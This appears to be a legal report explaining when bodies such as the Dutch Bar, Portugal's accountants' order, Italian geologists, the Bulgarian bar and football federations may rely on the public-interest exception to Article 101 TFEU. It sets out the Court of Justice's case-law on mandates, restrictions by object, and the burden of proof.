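# Which bodies may invoke a public-interest justification under EU competition law

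## The prohibition, the exception and the question of who may use it

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms and associations of firms from coordinating in ways that restrict competition. Read literally, it would cover many rules that few people object to, such as a bar council's conduct rules, which limit how lawyers compete, and anti-doping rules, which limit how athletes earn a living. Since 2002 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has therefore accepted that a restrictive rule can fall outside Article 101(1) if it serves a legitimate public interest and restricts competition no more than necessary. The Court created this public-interest exception, which does not appear in the Treaty, and lawyers often call it by the names of two early cases, *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*.

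It has never been obvious who may rely on the exception. Bar councils, accountants, geologists and football federations have all tried, as have private firms that policed their own market. This report ends by comparing their cases with that of the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by leading AI companies.

### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101(1) applies to agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices, meaning coordination that stops short of an agreement. The conduct must be capable of affecting trade between Member States and have the restriction of competition as its object or effect. The Treaty's examples include fixing prices, limiting production or technical development, and sharing out markets or sources of supply. An agreement that breaches the rule is automatically void. If all the plumbing companies in a country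 agreed on a standard call-out charge, they would breach Article 101(1). An agreement that covers the whole of one Member State can affect trade between Member States because it can help to keep foreign firms out.

An undertaking is any entity that offers goods or services on a market, whatever its legal form and whether or not it seeks a profit. This definition appears in *ROGON*, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2026) of 9 July, which concerned the German football federation's rules on players' agents. A self-employed plumber and a charity that sells second-hand clothes are both undertakings.

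An association of undertakings is a body, such as a plumbers' trade federation, that brings undertakings together and through which they can coordinate. *Associations of undertakings and their decisions in the wake of MasterCard* (Van Cleynenbreugel, 2015) draws two criteria from the case-law: who makes up the body and whose interests it serves. Legal form matters little. A non-profit company can qualify, as can a grouping with no legal personality or an association of other associations. Even a recommendation can count as a "decision" if the members feel bound by it. The payment-card company MasterCard was a cooperative of banks until 2006, when it listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2014 the Court of Justice still treated it as an association of undertakings, because the banks kept a part in its decision-making and shared its interest in the fees that banks pay one another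 on card transactions. So changing its corporate form does not take an industry body outside Article 101.

Restrictions of competition come in two kinds, and the difference matters a great deal for the public-interest exception. A restriction by object is coordination so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The standard cases are fixing prices, limiting output and allocating customers. A car-battery cartel is an ordinary example. VBB (2026), a law firm's competition bulletin, reported in January that the European Commission, which enforces the competition rules, had fined manufacturers and their trade association €72 million for taking part in it. Agreements about what firms buy, including labour, can be just as harmful as agreements about what they sell. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission imposed its first fine for a no-poach agreement, in which employers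 promise not to hire one another's staff, in its 2025 decision on the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo.

In *CD Tondela*, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2026) of 30 April on a no-poach agreement between Portuguese football clubs, the judges repeated that courts must interpret the category of restriction by object strictly. To decide whether an agreement falls within it, a court must examine the agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and the aims it objectively pursues from the standpoint of competition. Firms can restrict competition by object without intending to, and while also pursuing a legitimate aim.

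A restriction by effect is coordination that is unlawful only if someone shows that it restricts competition, actually or potentially. Suppose the plumbers' federation admits only plumbers who hold a gas-safety certificate, which takes a year to earn. That rule does not resemble a cartel, but it may still keep newcomers out and push prices up. Whoever challenges the rule has to show those effects.

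A restriction that Article 101(1) prohibits can still be lawful if it meets the four conditions of the Article 101(3) exemption. The arrangement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit; the restrictions must be indispensable; and the arrangement must not enable the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Suppose a dozen small plumbing firms agree on a rota, so that one of them answers emergency calls each night. They stop competing with one another at night, but their customers get a service that no single firm could staff. The rota might well meet the conditions, though it would be harder to defend if the firms also agreed on what to charge at night.

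### The public-interest exception as the Court now words it

*Wouters*, in 2002, concerned a Dutch Bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, and *Meca-Medina*, in 2006, the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules. For two decades the Court gave little guidance on how far the idea went. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, a blog post on the judgments of December 2023, counted only six earlier rulings. The formula now in use is the one in paragraphs 36 to 38 of *ROGON*. It has five elements:

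- The restriction pursues one or more legitimate objectives in the public interest that are not in themselves anticompetitive.
- The means chosen are suitable for attaining the objective.
- The means are necessary, in the sense that no other measure would work as well while restricting competition less.
- The harm to competition is in proportion to the objective. A rule that left no competition at all on the market would fail this condition.
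- The restriction is not a restriction by object.

The gas-safety certificate has a legitimate aim, preventing explosions, and is a suitable way to pursue it because it tests knowledge of gas fittings. Suitability also requires consistency. If the federation exempted everyone who was already a member, a court would doubt that the certificate was meant to protect safety. The Court reasoned similarly in *RRC Sports*, a case decided a week after *ROGON* on the agent rules of FIFA, world football's governing body. White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* explains that a rule limiting when agents could approach players failed because it exempted agents who already held an exclusive contract. The certificate would be hard to justify as necessary if a two-week course taught the same skills as a one-year course. It would be disproportionate if hardly anyone could obtain it and the few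 who did had the market to themselves.

In *RRC Sports*, decided in July 2026, the Court also ruled on which aims can support the exception. The European Commission had argued in an earlier decision on the International Skating Union that only non-economic aims count, but the Court did not address the point in 2023, according to the Wolters Kluwer post. White & Case report that, under *RRC Sports*, purely economic aims, such as correcting an imbalance of information between agents and their clients, cannot support the exception, whereas minimum professional and ethical standards and the protection of inexperienced players can. The distinction is not always easy to apply, since the plumbers' federation could describe the same certificate as a way to protect households from gas leaks or as a way to help them tell good plumbers from bad ones. After *RRC Sports*, the federation would have a much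 better chance with the first description, provided the evidence supported it.

A body can justify some of its rules even if it cannot justify others. The Court of Justice held in *ROGON* that judges should assess together those provisions that pursue a distinct objective or produce a distinct effect. They must assess provisions with different objectives or effects separately, unless the provisions are so closely linked that separating them would be artificial.

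The bar on restrictions by object has the most contested history of the five elements. The Court first stated it explicitly on 21 December 2023, in its judgment on the European Super League, and said it had been "implicitly but necessarily apparent" from an earlier case. The Wolters Kluwer post disputes this. In earlier judgments on Italian haulage tariffs and Bulgarian lawyers' fees, the Court had left the exception open for decisions with "the object or effect" of restricting competition. The post was written by someone who had acted against a federation, for the complainants in the skating union case. It objects that judges must now classify a restriction before they weigh its purpose, when they could have treated its harmful nature as one factor in the weighing. Steve Weatherill, a scholar of EU law, agreed in a comment below the post and called the Court's January 2024 treatment of the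 Bulgarian case a "shameless re-writing" of the earlier judgment.

The critics seem to be right about the history, but the Court restated the bar on justifying restrictions by object in both *CD Tondela* and *ROGON*. In *CD Tondela*, it explained that such restrictions are too harmful for a court to regard as justified and proportionate. An association that fixes prices for an admirable reason can therefore rely only on the Article 101(3) exemption.

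That exemption is open to every kind of restriction, but it is harder to obtain. A defendant must prove efficiency gains that outweigh the harm to competition and show that consumers get a fair share of them. In its 2023 sports cases, the Court required a benefit for each group of users, from amateur clubs to television viewers. The public-interest exception has no such requirement, so a safety rule can satisfy it without proof that preventing accidents leads to lower prices or better service. A rule that meets the conditions of the exception falls outside Article 101(1), while the exemption permits a rule that falls within it.

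In *CD Tondela* the Court of Justice required the party relying on the exception to show, with convincing arguments and evidence, that all its conditions are satisfied. Whoever alleges the infringement must first establish a restriction by effect, and the burden then shifts to the body that made the rule. If the plumbers' federation cannot produce evidence that shorter courses lead to more accidents, it loses on necessity, even if its instinct about gas safety is right.

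### Three questions that lawyers often run together

When a body defends a restrictive rule on public-interest grounds, a court has up to three things to decide:

1. Did the body act as a public authority when it made the rule, so that Article 101 does not apply at all?
2. If not, is it the kind of body that may plead the public-interest exception?
3. If so, does its rule meet the conditions?

Most of the confusion comes from the public mandate, a regulatory power or task that the law expressly gives to a body. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which referred *ROGON* to the EU Court of Justice, had noticed that outside sport only professional bodies with an express regulatory power had benefited from the exception. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that the exception required such a power.

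The Court of Justice instead considered the mandate when deciding whether Article 101 applies at all. In paragraphs 29 to 31 of *ROGON*, it described two situations in which a private body makes rules as a public authority. In the first, the body exercises powers typical of a public authority. In the second, it exercises a regulatory power that the Member State has expressly conferred on it, provided that it must act in the general public interest and under the state's effective control. The cases on state control, including one on an Italian road haulage committee, make this a demanding test. Binding rules that a body adopts in either situation are not decisions of an association of undertakings, so they fall outside Article 101. The state must still ensure that the body does not use its position to draw firms into anticompetitive behaviour.

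A public mandate therefore bears chiefly on whether Article 101 applies. A body with a mandate and proper state control does not need the exception, because its rule falls outside the prohibition. A body with a mandate but too little state control is subject to Article 101 and has to plead the exception like anyone else. The Dutch Bar, a professional order created by law, was in this position in *Wouters*. A body with no mandate is also subject to Article 101, and the German football federation is the clearest case. The German Government told the Court at the hearing that the legislature had given the federation no express authorisation. The Court treated this as a reason to apply Article 101 to the federation's rules, but not as a reason to refuse the exception.

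How a body is classified depends on the capacity in which it made the rule in dispute. A professional order, for example, may act as a public authority when it exercises a power the state has delegated to it, and as an association of undertakings when it adopts some other rule on its own initiative.

The mandate also remains relevant once Article 101 applies. In *CD Tondela* the Court of Justice contrasted the clubs' agreement with rules that sports associations adopt under their statutes and under missions that public authorities have entrusted to them or recognise. It drew the contrast while discussing whether the agreement restricted competition by object, a classification that can rule out the exception altogether. At that stage, a body has less to rely on if it has neither a mandate nor a regulatory role that public authorities recognise without having conferred it by law.

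The question of who may use the exception is the least settled of the three. When the Court described the exception in December 2023, it referred to rules from "an association such as a professional association or a sporting association". The Wolters Kluwer post suggested that, given this wording, agreements on sustainability standards, for instance, might not qualify. Competition authorities had been no more certain. In draft guidelines, the Dutch authority did not rule out the exception for sustainability agreements but found the doctrine "still insufficiently clear". The Commission dealt with it in a footnote to its own guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

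The 2026 wording is wider. The formula in *ROGON* refers to any agreement between undertakings, any decision by an association of undertakings and any concerted practice, and does not mention professions or sport. *CD Tondela* adds that the form of the coordination between an association and its members does not matter. This language does not seem to exclude any class of association. However, all of these judgments are about football, and the formal answer in *ROGON* concerns "regulations adopted by a sports federation" because the German court had asked about those. The reasoning can fairly be read as allowing an ordinary trade association to plead the exception too, but the Court has not yet had to decide the point.

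A national court usually decides whether a given rule meets the conditions, because most of these cases reach the Court of Justice as requests for a preliminary ruling. In a preliminary ruling, the Court answers a national court's question about what EU law means in a pending dispute; the national court must follow the answer but decides the dispute itself, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's press notice *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026) explains. Since suitability, necessity and proportionality depend on evidence that the national court is better placed to examine, the Court often sets out the test, gives some guidance and leaves the result to the national court.

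The Court leaves more to national courts in some cases than in others. In *ROGON* it left the German judges to apply every condition to the federation's rules. In *RRC Sports* it held that two of FIFA's rules were restrictions by object, as Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem* points out, but it left most of the remaining rules to the court in Mainz. A ruling that a body may plead the exception therefore does not establish that the body's rule is lawful.

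## The Dutch Bar and the Portuguese accountants: professional orders created by law

The public-interest exception began with the Dutch Bar, a professional order created by statute to which every lawyer registered in the Netherlands had to belong. In 2013 the Portuguese order of accountants, also created by law, pleaded the exception and failed. Both bodies had public mandates under law, so something else must explain the different outcomes.

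### The Dutch Bar and its ban on partnerships with accountants

The Dutch constitution allows the legislature to set up public bodies for the professions and give them rule-making powers. In 1952 the legislature created one for lawyers, the Bar of the Netherlands, by passing the Advocatenwet, the law that governs the profession. According to the *Wouters* ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Judgment of the Court of 19 February 2002* (2002), every lawyer registered in the Netherlands belonged to the Bar. Its regulations bound all of them, as well as lawyers from other Member States who came to practise there.

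Lawyers ran the Bar at every level. The district bars elected delegates to a national College, which adopted the regulations, and the delegates elected a General Council. The national authorities had no say in who sat on these bodies. The statute required the Council both to ensure "the proper practice of the profession" and to defend the rights and interests of lawyers, two tasks that could conflict. After adopting a regulation, the Bar sent it to the Ministry of Justice. The Crown then had six months to suspend or annul it if it was contrary to law or to the public interest, but could not write a replacement.

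In 1993 the College adopted a regulation on joint practice. A lawyer could share profits, risk or control with members of another profession only if the General Council had accredited that profession. It had accredited notaries, tax consultants and patent agents. The regulation's preamble named accountants as an example of a profession lawyers could not form partnerships with.

Two lawyers challenged the ban. Mr Wouters was a partner in the tax consultancy of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accountancy groups, and wanted to practise law in Rotterdam under its name. Mr Savelbergh wanted to join a tax consultancy belonging to a rival group, Price Waterhouse. Tax consultants were an accredited profession, but the Bar's supervisory boards considered each group as a whole and refused both men in July 1995 because the groups included accountants.

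The challengers suspected that the Bar was protecting lawyers from large competitors. They told the Court that the Bar had tightened its rules in 1991, when it received its first request for a partnership with an accountant. They also quoted the Bar's dean, who had compared such a partnership to "the marriage of a mouse and an elephant".

The Amsterdam District Court held, without considering motive, that competition law did not apply to the Bar because a statute had established the Bar under public law to serve a public interest. On appeal, the Dutch Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether that was right.

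### Why statutory powers did not take the Bar outside Article 101

The German, Austrian and Portuguese Governments supported the Bar, arguing that a body of this kind exercises public authority. The German Government added that each Member State may decide how to organise its own law-making, and may therefore delegate it to a professional body with democratic legitimacy. It warned that treating the rules of such bodies as decisions of associations of undertakings would call all professional regulation into question.

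The Court disagreed. Lawyers offer services for a fee and bear the losses if their practices fail, so they are undertakings. When the Bar made rules about how they could organise their firms, it was regulating an economic activity, not exercising powers typical of a public authority. In support, the Court noted that the Bar's governing bodies consisted only of lawyers elected by other lawyers, and that the statute's reference to the "proper practice of the profession" did not bind the Bar to specified public-interest criteria when it made rules. The Court considered it immaterial that public law governed the Bar's constitution.

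Philippe Léger, the Advocate General in the case, had examined the state's influence more closely. At the hearing, he asked the Bar and the Dutch Government whether any binding provision obliged the Bar to take the public interest into account (Léger 2001, *Opinion of Advocate General Léger*). The Government cited the Crown's power of annulment, and the Bar cited the statutory phrase "proper practice". Neither answer persuaded him. The Crown might not step in, and its power to annul a rule did not oblige the Bar to pursue the public interest when writing one. The phrase "proper practice" was vague enough for the Bar to rely on it while defending lawyers' common interests.

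His distinction between a limit and a duty is useful. Many trade associations operate under laws that could invalidate their rules, but that does not make them public authorities. The Dutch Bar was closer to the state than most of them, but the statute still left the content of the Bar's rules to the lawyers.

Léger also answered the argument that a public task is enough by itself. The Court had already classified a Dutch association of specialist doctors as an association of undertakings even though it had statutory regulatory powers, and the Italian national council of customs agents even though it could strike its members off the professional register. Rule-making and disciplinary powers had not made either body part of the state.

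The French Government and the representative body for Europe's bars proposed a compromise, under which the Bar would count as an association of undertakings only when it acted exclusively in its members' interests. Léger rejected this too. Under this test, a court that accepted the Bar's account of its purpose would have had no reason to ask, under Article 101, whether the ban was necessary. The Court instead found first that the rule fell within competition law, and then considered its purpose.

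Member States could still keep an order's rules outside Article 101 by defining the public-interest criteria themselves and keeping the power to make the final decision. In answer to the German Government's complaint about autonomy, the Court said that they were free to choose between that system and leaving the rules to the order alone.

### Why the Court accepted the ban

The Court first found that the ban restricted competition. Business clients often need legal and accounting advice on the same transaction, and a firm of lawyers and accountants could offer both, perhaps more cheaply. Luxembourg had argued that the ban protected competition, because without it a few large international firms might take over the market for legal services. The judges took this risk seriously, since a handful of firms dominated accountancy. But they rejected the argument because the ban applied whatever the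 size of the firms concerned, and less extreme measures could have preserved enough competition.

The Bar succeeded on a different ground. The CJEU held that a restrictive decision does not necessarily breach Article 101(1), and that a court must look at its context and objectives. The Bar's public mandate helped it here. Dutch law had entrusted it with the proper practice of the profession, whose essential rules required lawyers to act independently and only in the client's interest, avoid conflicts of interest and keep professional secrets. Dutch accountants had no comparable duties. They audited clients' accounts and gave outsiders an opinion on whether those accounts were reliable.

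When a company asks its lawyer about a contract that could prove very costly, the lawyer must keep the conversation secret. The company's auditor must judge whether its accounts give a reliable picture of its finances. If the lawyer and the auditor are partners, these duties conflict. The Court held that the Bar was entitled to think that lawyers in such a firm might no longer be able to advise independently and in strict secrecy. Some other Member States allowed these partnerships, but that did not show that the Dutch ban was unnecessary, because the rules governing the two professions differed from country to country.

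The Court gave the Bar considerable latitude. It asked whether the Bar "could reasonably have considered" the ban necessary, and did not examine alternatives closely. The Bar already had directives for partnerships with the accredited professions, which required lawyers to open a separate file for each shared case, keep their archives apart, refuse work that conflicted with a partner's and keep a register of the documents they passed on. The Court reproduced these directives in its judgment, but when it considered less restrictive means, it did not explain why similar precautions would have been inadequate for accountants. There may be a good reason, since separate files do little to help when a partner's job is to certify the same client's accounts.

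A bar council that defended the same ban today would probably face closer scrutiny, because under the standard of proof in *CD Tondela*, a reasonable belief that the ban is necessary may not be enough.

### The Portuguese accountants and their training credits

The Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas, or OTOC, was Portugal's order of chartered accountants. The Central and East European Moot Court Competition's *Moot Bundle* (2022) reprints the 2013 judgment on it in full. OTOC was a public legal person under a decree-law, and accountants had to register with it. It granted the professional title, set ethical rules and disciplined its members, with sanctions ranging from a warning to removal from the order. Like the Dutch Bar, it also had to defend its members' interests. Its statutory powers included the power to "plan, organise and provide compulsory training schemes" for members.

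OTOC required accountants to earn an average of 35 training credits a year. An hour of training earned 1.5 credits, so the requirement came to a little over 23 hours. Only courses that OTOC provided or approved counted. A regulation that OTOC's predecessor adopted in May 2007 divided these courses into two types:

- *Institutional training* covered new legislation, ethics and professional conduct, in events of no more than 16 hours. Only OTOC could provide it, and every accountant had to earn 12 credits a year from it.
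- *Professional training* covered topics central to the profession, in courses of more than 16 hours. Other bodies could provide it with OTOC's approval, and OTOC provided it as well.

The 12 reserved credits made up about a third of the annual requirement, or eight hours of training. This was OTOC's minimum share, because accountants could earn the other 23 credits from it too. The time limits seem to have strengthened its position further. A training company could not offer credits for a one-day course on a new tax law, since its courses had to last more than 16 hours, while OTOC could cover the same law in a day. The Court left it to the Portuguese judges to confirm that the rules worked this way.

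Rivals also needed OTOC's permission to compete for the remaining credits. All except universities and bodies that the law already authorised to train had to register with the order and pay €200 to apply. They then had to seek approval for each course at least three months before it started, pay another €100, and disclose the course's price and detailed programme to an organisation that sold competing courses. OTOC's own courses needed no approval. OTOC granted most applications, but refused some, left others undecided after more than five months, and took more than a year to answer others. Two training bodies refused to register because they thought the regulation restricted them unduly.

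After complaints in 2006 and 2009, the Portuguese competition authority decided on 7 May 2010 that OTOC had restricted competition and abused a dominant position in the market for compulsory accountancy training. It fined OTOC €229,300, according to *Concorrência* (2010), a report by the Portuguese news agency Lusa. Osswald reported in *AdC condena OTOC por abuso de posição dominante* (2010) that OTOC's president called the decision unfair and said he would go as far as the European courts if necessary. The Lisbon Commercial Court annulled the finding of abuse but upheld the finding under Article 101, and the fine fell to €90,000. OTOC appealed again, and the Lisbon Court of Appeal referred the case to the Court of Justice.

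### A legal duty to train, and a choice about how to do it

Portuguese law required OTOC to set up a system of compulsory training, whereas the Dutch statute permitted the Bar to regulate partnerships. OTOC could therefore argue, as the Dutch Bar could not, that it had only carried out a legal obligation.

The Court compared the restrictions with the statute, which required OTOC to organise training but did not give it an exclusive right to provide any of it or set conditions for rival trainers. OTOC had introduced both in its own regulation, without any input from the state. Its managing bodies consisted entirely of its members, and no public authority took part in choosing them. The rules on credits were therefore "a matter for it alone". The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-1/12 Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013), states in its headline that a legal duty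 to organise training does not remove an association's rules from EU law.

Competition Bulletin's *Anticompetitive behaviour by professional regulators* (2013) explains the result on the basis that the law left OTOC free to decide how to arrange the training, so OTOC was responsible for its decisions. A professional order therefore needs to show that the restriction itself comes from the law, and a statute that merely mentions the subject will not help it much.

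OTOC also pointed out that its regulation concerned training, whereas its members worked in accounting. The Court replied that an association can infringe Article 101 on a market where it does business itself, even if its members work on another. OTOC did not seek a profit, but this made no difference because it competed for customers with training companies that did.

### Why OTOC could plead the exception but not satisfy it

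The Court then considered the exception, following its approach in *Wouters*, without asking whether an order of accountants could rely on a doctrine devised for a bar council. Competition Bulletin regards this as the most notable part of a judgment that otherwise contained little new. OTOC would have lost even if the Court had qualified or abandoned *Wouters*, but the Court chose to apply it.

Lawyers still disagreed about what kind of doctrine it was. Some saw the beginnings of a "rule of reason", a general weighing of good and bad effects. The competition lawyer Richard Whish preferred the term "regulatory ancillarity", meaning that courts may overlook the incidental anticompetitive effects of a measure whose main purpose is regulatory. The disagreement affects who may use the exception. Under a general rule of reason, it would be hard to exclude any group of firms with a good enough justification,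 whereas Whish's version most naturally covers bodies that regulate. OTOC and the Dutch Bar were both regulators, so the Court did not have to choose in either case.

OTOC easily passed the early stages of the analysis. The Court accepted that OTOC wanted to guarantee the quality of accountants' services, and that compulsory training helped to do this and so contributed to the sound administration of companies' accounts and tax affairs. It treated the regulation as one to assess by its effects, and the exception is still available for regulations in that category.

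OTOC's regulation failed the necessity test. It eliminated competition for a substantial part of the training market and imposed discriminatory conditions on the rest. The Court did not see how excluding rivals from courses shorter than 16 hours improved accountants' work. For other courses, which required its approval, OTOC could have protected quality by monitoring trainers against clearly defined, transparent, non-discriminatory and reviewable criteria. One of the existing criteria, a "proven ability to provide training", was so vague that OTOC could have accepted or rejected almost any trainer.

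The regulation did not qualify for exemption under Article 101(3) either, because OTOC could eliminate competition for a substantial part of the training and the restrictions were not essential. OTOC also relied on Article 106(2) of the Treaty, which relaxes the competition rules for undertakings entrusted with services of general economic interest, where applying the rules would obstruct their task. This was perhaps the provision best suited to an argument based on a statutory duty. But the Court found nothing in the file to suggest that training accountants was such a service, or that competition would prevent OTOC from carrying out its task. It left the Portuguese court to verify the effects on the market, but OTOC had little chance of success under its guidance.

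### The regulator that sold what it regulated

The clearest difference between the two orders is that only OTOC sold services in the market it regulated. In answering another question in *Wouters*, the CJEU found that the Dutch Bar carried on no economic activity of its own. The Bar did not sell legal services, and it gained no clients by turning down Mr Wouters. OTOC sold training, required accountants to buy a minimum amount of it, and decided which competitors could supply the rest. The Court thought that this power to approve competitors, without limits, obligations or review, could lead OTOC to favour its own courses.

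The Bar was not disinterested, since the lawyers who governed it had firms of their own that stood to lose clients to the big accountancy groups. The dean's remark about the mouse and the elephant suggests that they were aware of this risk. The Court nevertheless judged the ban by whether it was reasonably necessary to protect independence and secrecy, and a possible benefit to lawyers did not invalidate it.

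The Court's proposed alternative would have allowed OTOC both to regulate training and to sell it, provided that other trainers had equal access to the market. Such conflicts of interest make a court more suspicious of a rule, but OTOC lost because its restrictions contributed so little to the quality of accountants' work.

The alternatives in the two cases also differed in how much they would have harmed the public interest. OTOC could have given up its reserved credits and treated its competitors fairly, and every accountant would still have completed 35 credits of approved training. For the Dutch Bar, anything short of a ban would have put some lawyers and auditors in the same firm, which it wanted to prevent. Limiting the size of the accountancy partner, for example, might have kept the legal market competitive, but small auditors certify accounts too. This makes the outcome in *Wouters*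 easier to understand, although the Court could have examined the Bar's own precautions for mixed partnerships more carefully.

Compulsory membership made both sets of rules more restrictive. A Dutch lawyer who disliked the partnership ban could not resign from the Bar and stay on its register. A Portuguese accountant who ignored the training rules risked suspension for up to three years or expulsion from the order. Compulsory membership also affected training companies, because accountants had little reason to pay for courses that would not count towards their credits. An order can argue that compulsory membership protects the public better because no practitioner can escape the standards, but it still has to show that the particular standard is necessary.

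## The Italian geologists and other orders that set fees

Unlike the Dutch ban on partnerships and the Portuguese training rules, some professional orders' rules govern what members charge their clients. These fee rules usually have some basis in law, and those of three orders have reached the Court of Justice: the Italian geologists' in 2013, the Bulgarian bar's in 2017 and 2024, and the Lithuanian notaries' in 2024. In the 2013 and 2017 judgments, the Court let national judges consider whether the fee rules protected the public. In January 2024, it ruled that no body that fixes prices can use that defence, even if it has a statutory power to fix them.

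### The geologists' code and the dignity of the profession

To practise in Italy, geologists must join a register run by the National Association of Geologists. Under a law of 1963, everyone on the register belongs to the association and votes for its National Council. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber), 18 July 2013* (2013) lists the Council's statutory tasks, which included keeping the register, enforcing the profession's rules and disciplining members. A geologist who offended against the "integrity or dignity" of the profession risked a reprimand, suspension for up to a year or removal from the register. The Council could also determine fees "if requested".

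The state had published fee scales for geologists in ministerial decrees of 1971 and 2001. In July 2006 Italy abolished compulsory fixed and minimum fees for the professions, and gave professional bodies until 1 January 2007 to amend their codes of conduct to comply. But the Civil Code still required a professional's pay to be commensurate with the scale of the work and the dignity of the profession.

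The Council approved its code on 19 December 2006, two weeks before the deadline. Three articles dealt with fees:

- Article 17 told geologists to comply with the 2006 reform, but also described the old ministerial scales as a "legitimate and objective" reference for setting fees.
- Article 18 required every fee to be commensurate with the scale and difficulty of the task, the knowledge and commitment it required, and the dignity of the profession. The association was to monitor compliance.
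- Article 19 applied similar criteria to bids for public contracts, even where the public authority had lawfully chosen not to use the scales.

The Italian competition authority decided in June 2010 that the code encouraged geologists to keep using the scales. It thought the code's mention of the reform was unlikely to make them realise they could agree fees freely with clients. It also thought geologists might assume the scales were still compulsory, because the code did not explain what a dignified fee was.

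The regional administrative court for Lazio upheld the decision in February 2011 but accepted only part of its reasoning. The court agreed that calling the scales a legitimate reference led geologists to apply them, but found too little evidence that the word "dignity" made the scales binding. The geologists and the authority both appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

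### What the Court decided about the geologists, and what it left open

The geologists' Council had proposed a long list of questions, several of which challenged the idea of treating a profession like a trade. It asked whether EU law equated a professional association with a commercial cartel, and whether an authority could treat members' compulsory subscriptions as the profits of anticompetitive conduct. The Council of State found many of the questions vague and reworded them. The Court concentrated on whether Article 101 prevents a professional association from making dignity a criterion for fees when it can punish members who charge below a certain level. It described that situation as comparable to fixing minimum fees.

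The Court readily found that the order acted as an association of undertakings because, like the Dutch Bar, it was regulating a profession whose members sell services. The code was a "decision" because geologists had to follow it and faced penalties if they did not. Since every geologist in Italy had to belong to the order, the code covered the whole country and could therefore affect trade between Member States.

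This reasoning did not rely on the power to determine fees on request. That power seems to have concerned individual cases, whereas the code applied to every fee that a geologist charged.

On the public-interest exception, the Court said in paragraph 53 that a judge must look at the overall context of the decision, particularly its objectives, which here were to give the consumers of geologists' services "the necessary guarantees". The judge must then ask whether the restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing those objectives and, under paragraph 54, whether the restrictions are limited to what is necessary to achieve them. The Court did not require the order to show anything more about its public mandate before relying on the exception.

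The Court also did not decide whether the code met the test. It could not tell from the file whether the dignity criterion was necessary, partly because the code also contained several other criteria closely linked to the quality of the work. It left the Italian judges to decide whether the code restricted competition and whether the dignity criterion was necessary to protect consumers, after examining the whole national legal framework and how the association applied the code in practice.

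The other criteria probably weakened the geologists' case, because Article 18 already required fees to reflect a survey's difficulty and the specialist knowledge it called for. A geologist might be able to survey a building plot cheaply because she had recently surveyed the one next door. Her fee might match the work involved and still look undignified, but it is hard to see what her client would gain if she charged more. The geologists' best reply was that the Civil Code already imposed the dignity criterion, so they had only repeated the law. The instruction to consider the whole legal framework left the Italian court free to take that into account.

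### Bulgaria's statutory minimum fees

The Bulgarian legislature gave its bar a much more explicit power over prices. Lawyers and clients could agree fees, but not below the minimum that the Supreme Council of the Legal Profession had set for the type of service. A lawyer who agreed to less committed a disciplinary offence. When a court ordered the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, it could reduce an excessive fee, but not below the same minimum, so the loser could have to pay at least that amount for a lawyer it had never hired.

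The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 23 November 2017* (2017), known as *CHEZ Elektro Bulgaria*, arose from two small claims before the Sofia District Court. In one, an electricity company asked for 60 leva in lawyers' fees from a Mr Kotsev, when the minimum for such a case was 300 leva (about €154).

The statutory power did not make the tariff a public measure. The Supreme Council's members were all lawyers elected by lawyers. The law required fees to be "fair and justified" but contained no specific criterion to ensure that the minimum amounts were in the general interest. The only outside review came from the Supreme Administrative Court, which could check whether the tariff complied with the constitution and the law. This fell short of state control, so the Supreme Council was acting as an association of undertakings.

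Bulgaria's own conduct was also at issue because the state supported the tariff. Article 101 is addressed to firms, but Member States have a duty under the EU Treaties to cooperate with the Union. The Court has long held that they breach this duty if they require firms to make anticompetitive agreements, reinforce the effects of such agreements, or delegate economic decisions to private operators. A law that makes a profession's price-fixing compulsory can therefore be unlawful too.

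The Court said that the tariff amounted to horizontal price-fixing (price-fixing among competitors). But it followed its approach in the geologists' case and asked the Sofia court to decide whether minimum fees were necessary for a legitimate objective. So in 2017 a professional order that fixed its members' prices could still plead the exception.

### How the Court closed the exception for the Bulgarian bar

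The Sofia District Court took up the invitation in its next case, in which a company called Em akaunt BG had sued its insurer for about €8,241 over a stolen vehicle. The company claimed 1,070 leva in lawyer's fees. The insurer called this excessive, and the court reduced it to 943 leva, about €482. The company then asked the court to review that figure, arguing that it was below the statutory minimum.

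According to the Court of Justice's *Em akaunt BG* (2024), the Sofia court thought the minimum fees were justified. The legislature had not stated their purpose, but the court had no doubt that it was to ensure the quality of lawyers' work. It reasoned that a guaranteed minimum gave lawyers enough income to live decently, provide a good service and keep developing professionally. It put gross fees at about €21 an hour, a modest amount. Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation was less convinced, having pointed out that minimum fees alone could not stop a lawyer from doing mediocre work and that judges also had to consider the profession's ethical rules.

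The Sofia court sent the Court of Justice ten questions, many of them about how to carry out the assessment that the Court had left to it in 2017. It asked which party had to prove that the tariff was proportionate, and whether judges should examine the tariff as a whole or the fee in each case. It also asked whether a tariff could depend on the nature and value of a claim but not on the complexity of the facts.

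The Court of Justice did not need to answer most of these questions because it held that a professional body restricts competition by object when it fixes minimum fees, "irrespective of the level at which minimum prices are fixed". The bar therefore could not rely on the exception by arguing that the fees protected the quality of legal services.

In 2024 the Court of Justice also said that it had mentioned the exception in its 2017 judgment only in case the Sofia court found that the tariff restricted competition merely by effect. But the Court had already described the tariff in that judgment as the horizontal fixing of mandatory minimum prices, and it cited that description in 2024 when it classified the tariff as a restriction by object.

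The Sofia court also suggested that the figures could be kept because every lawyer had to belong to the association, so its tariff might reflect the market price. The Court replied that a price fixed by everyone in a market cannot be the market price. A judge who finds that such a tariff infringes Article 101 must set aside the legislation that makes it compulsory, even when the person ordered to pay the costs never signed an agreement with the lawyer.

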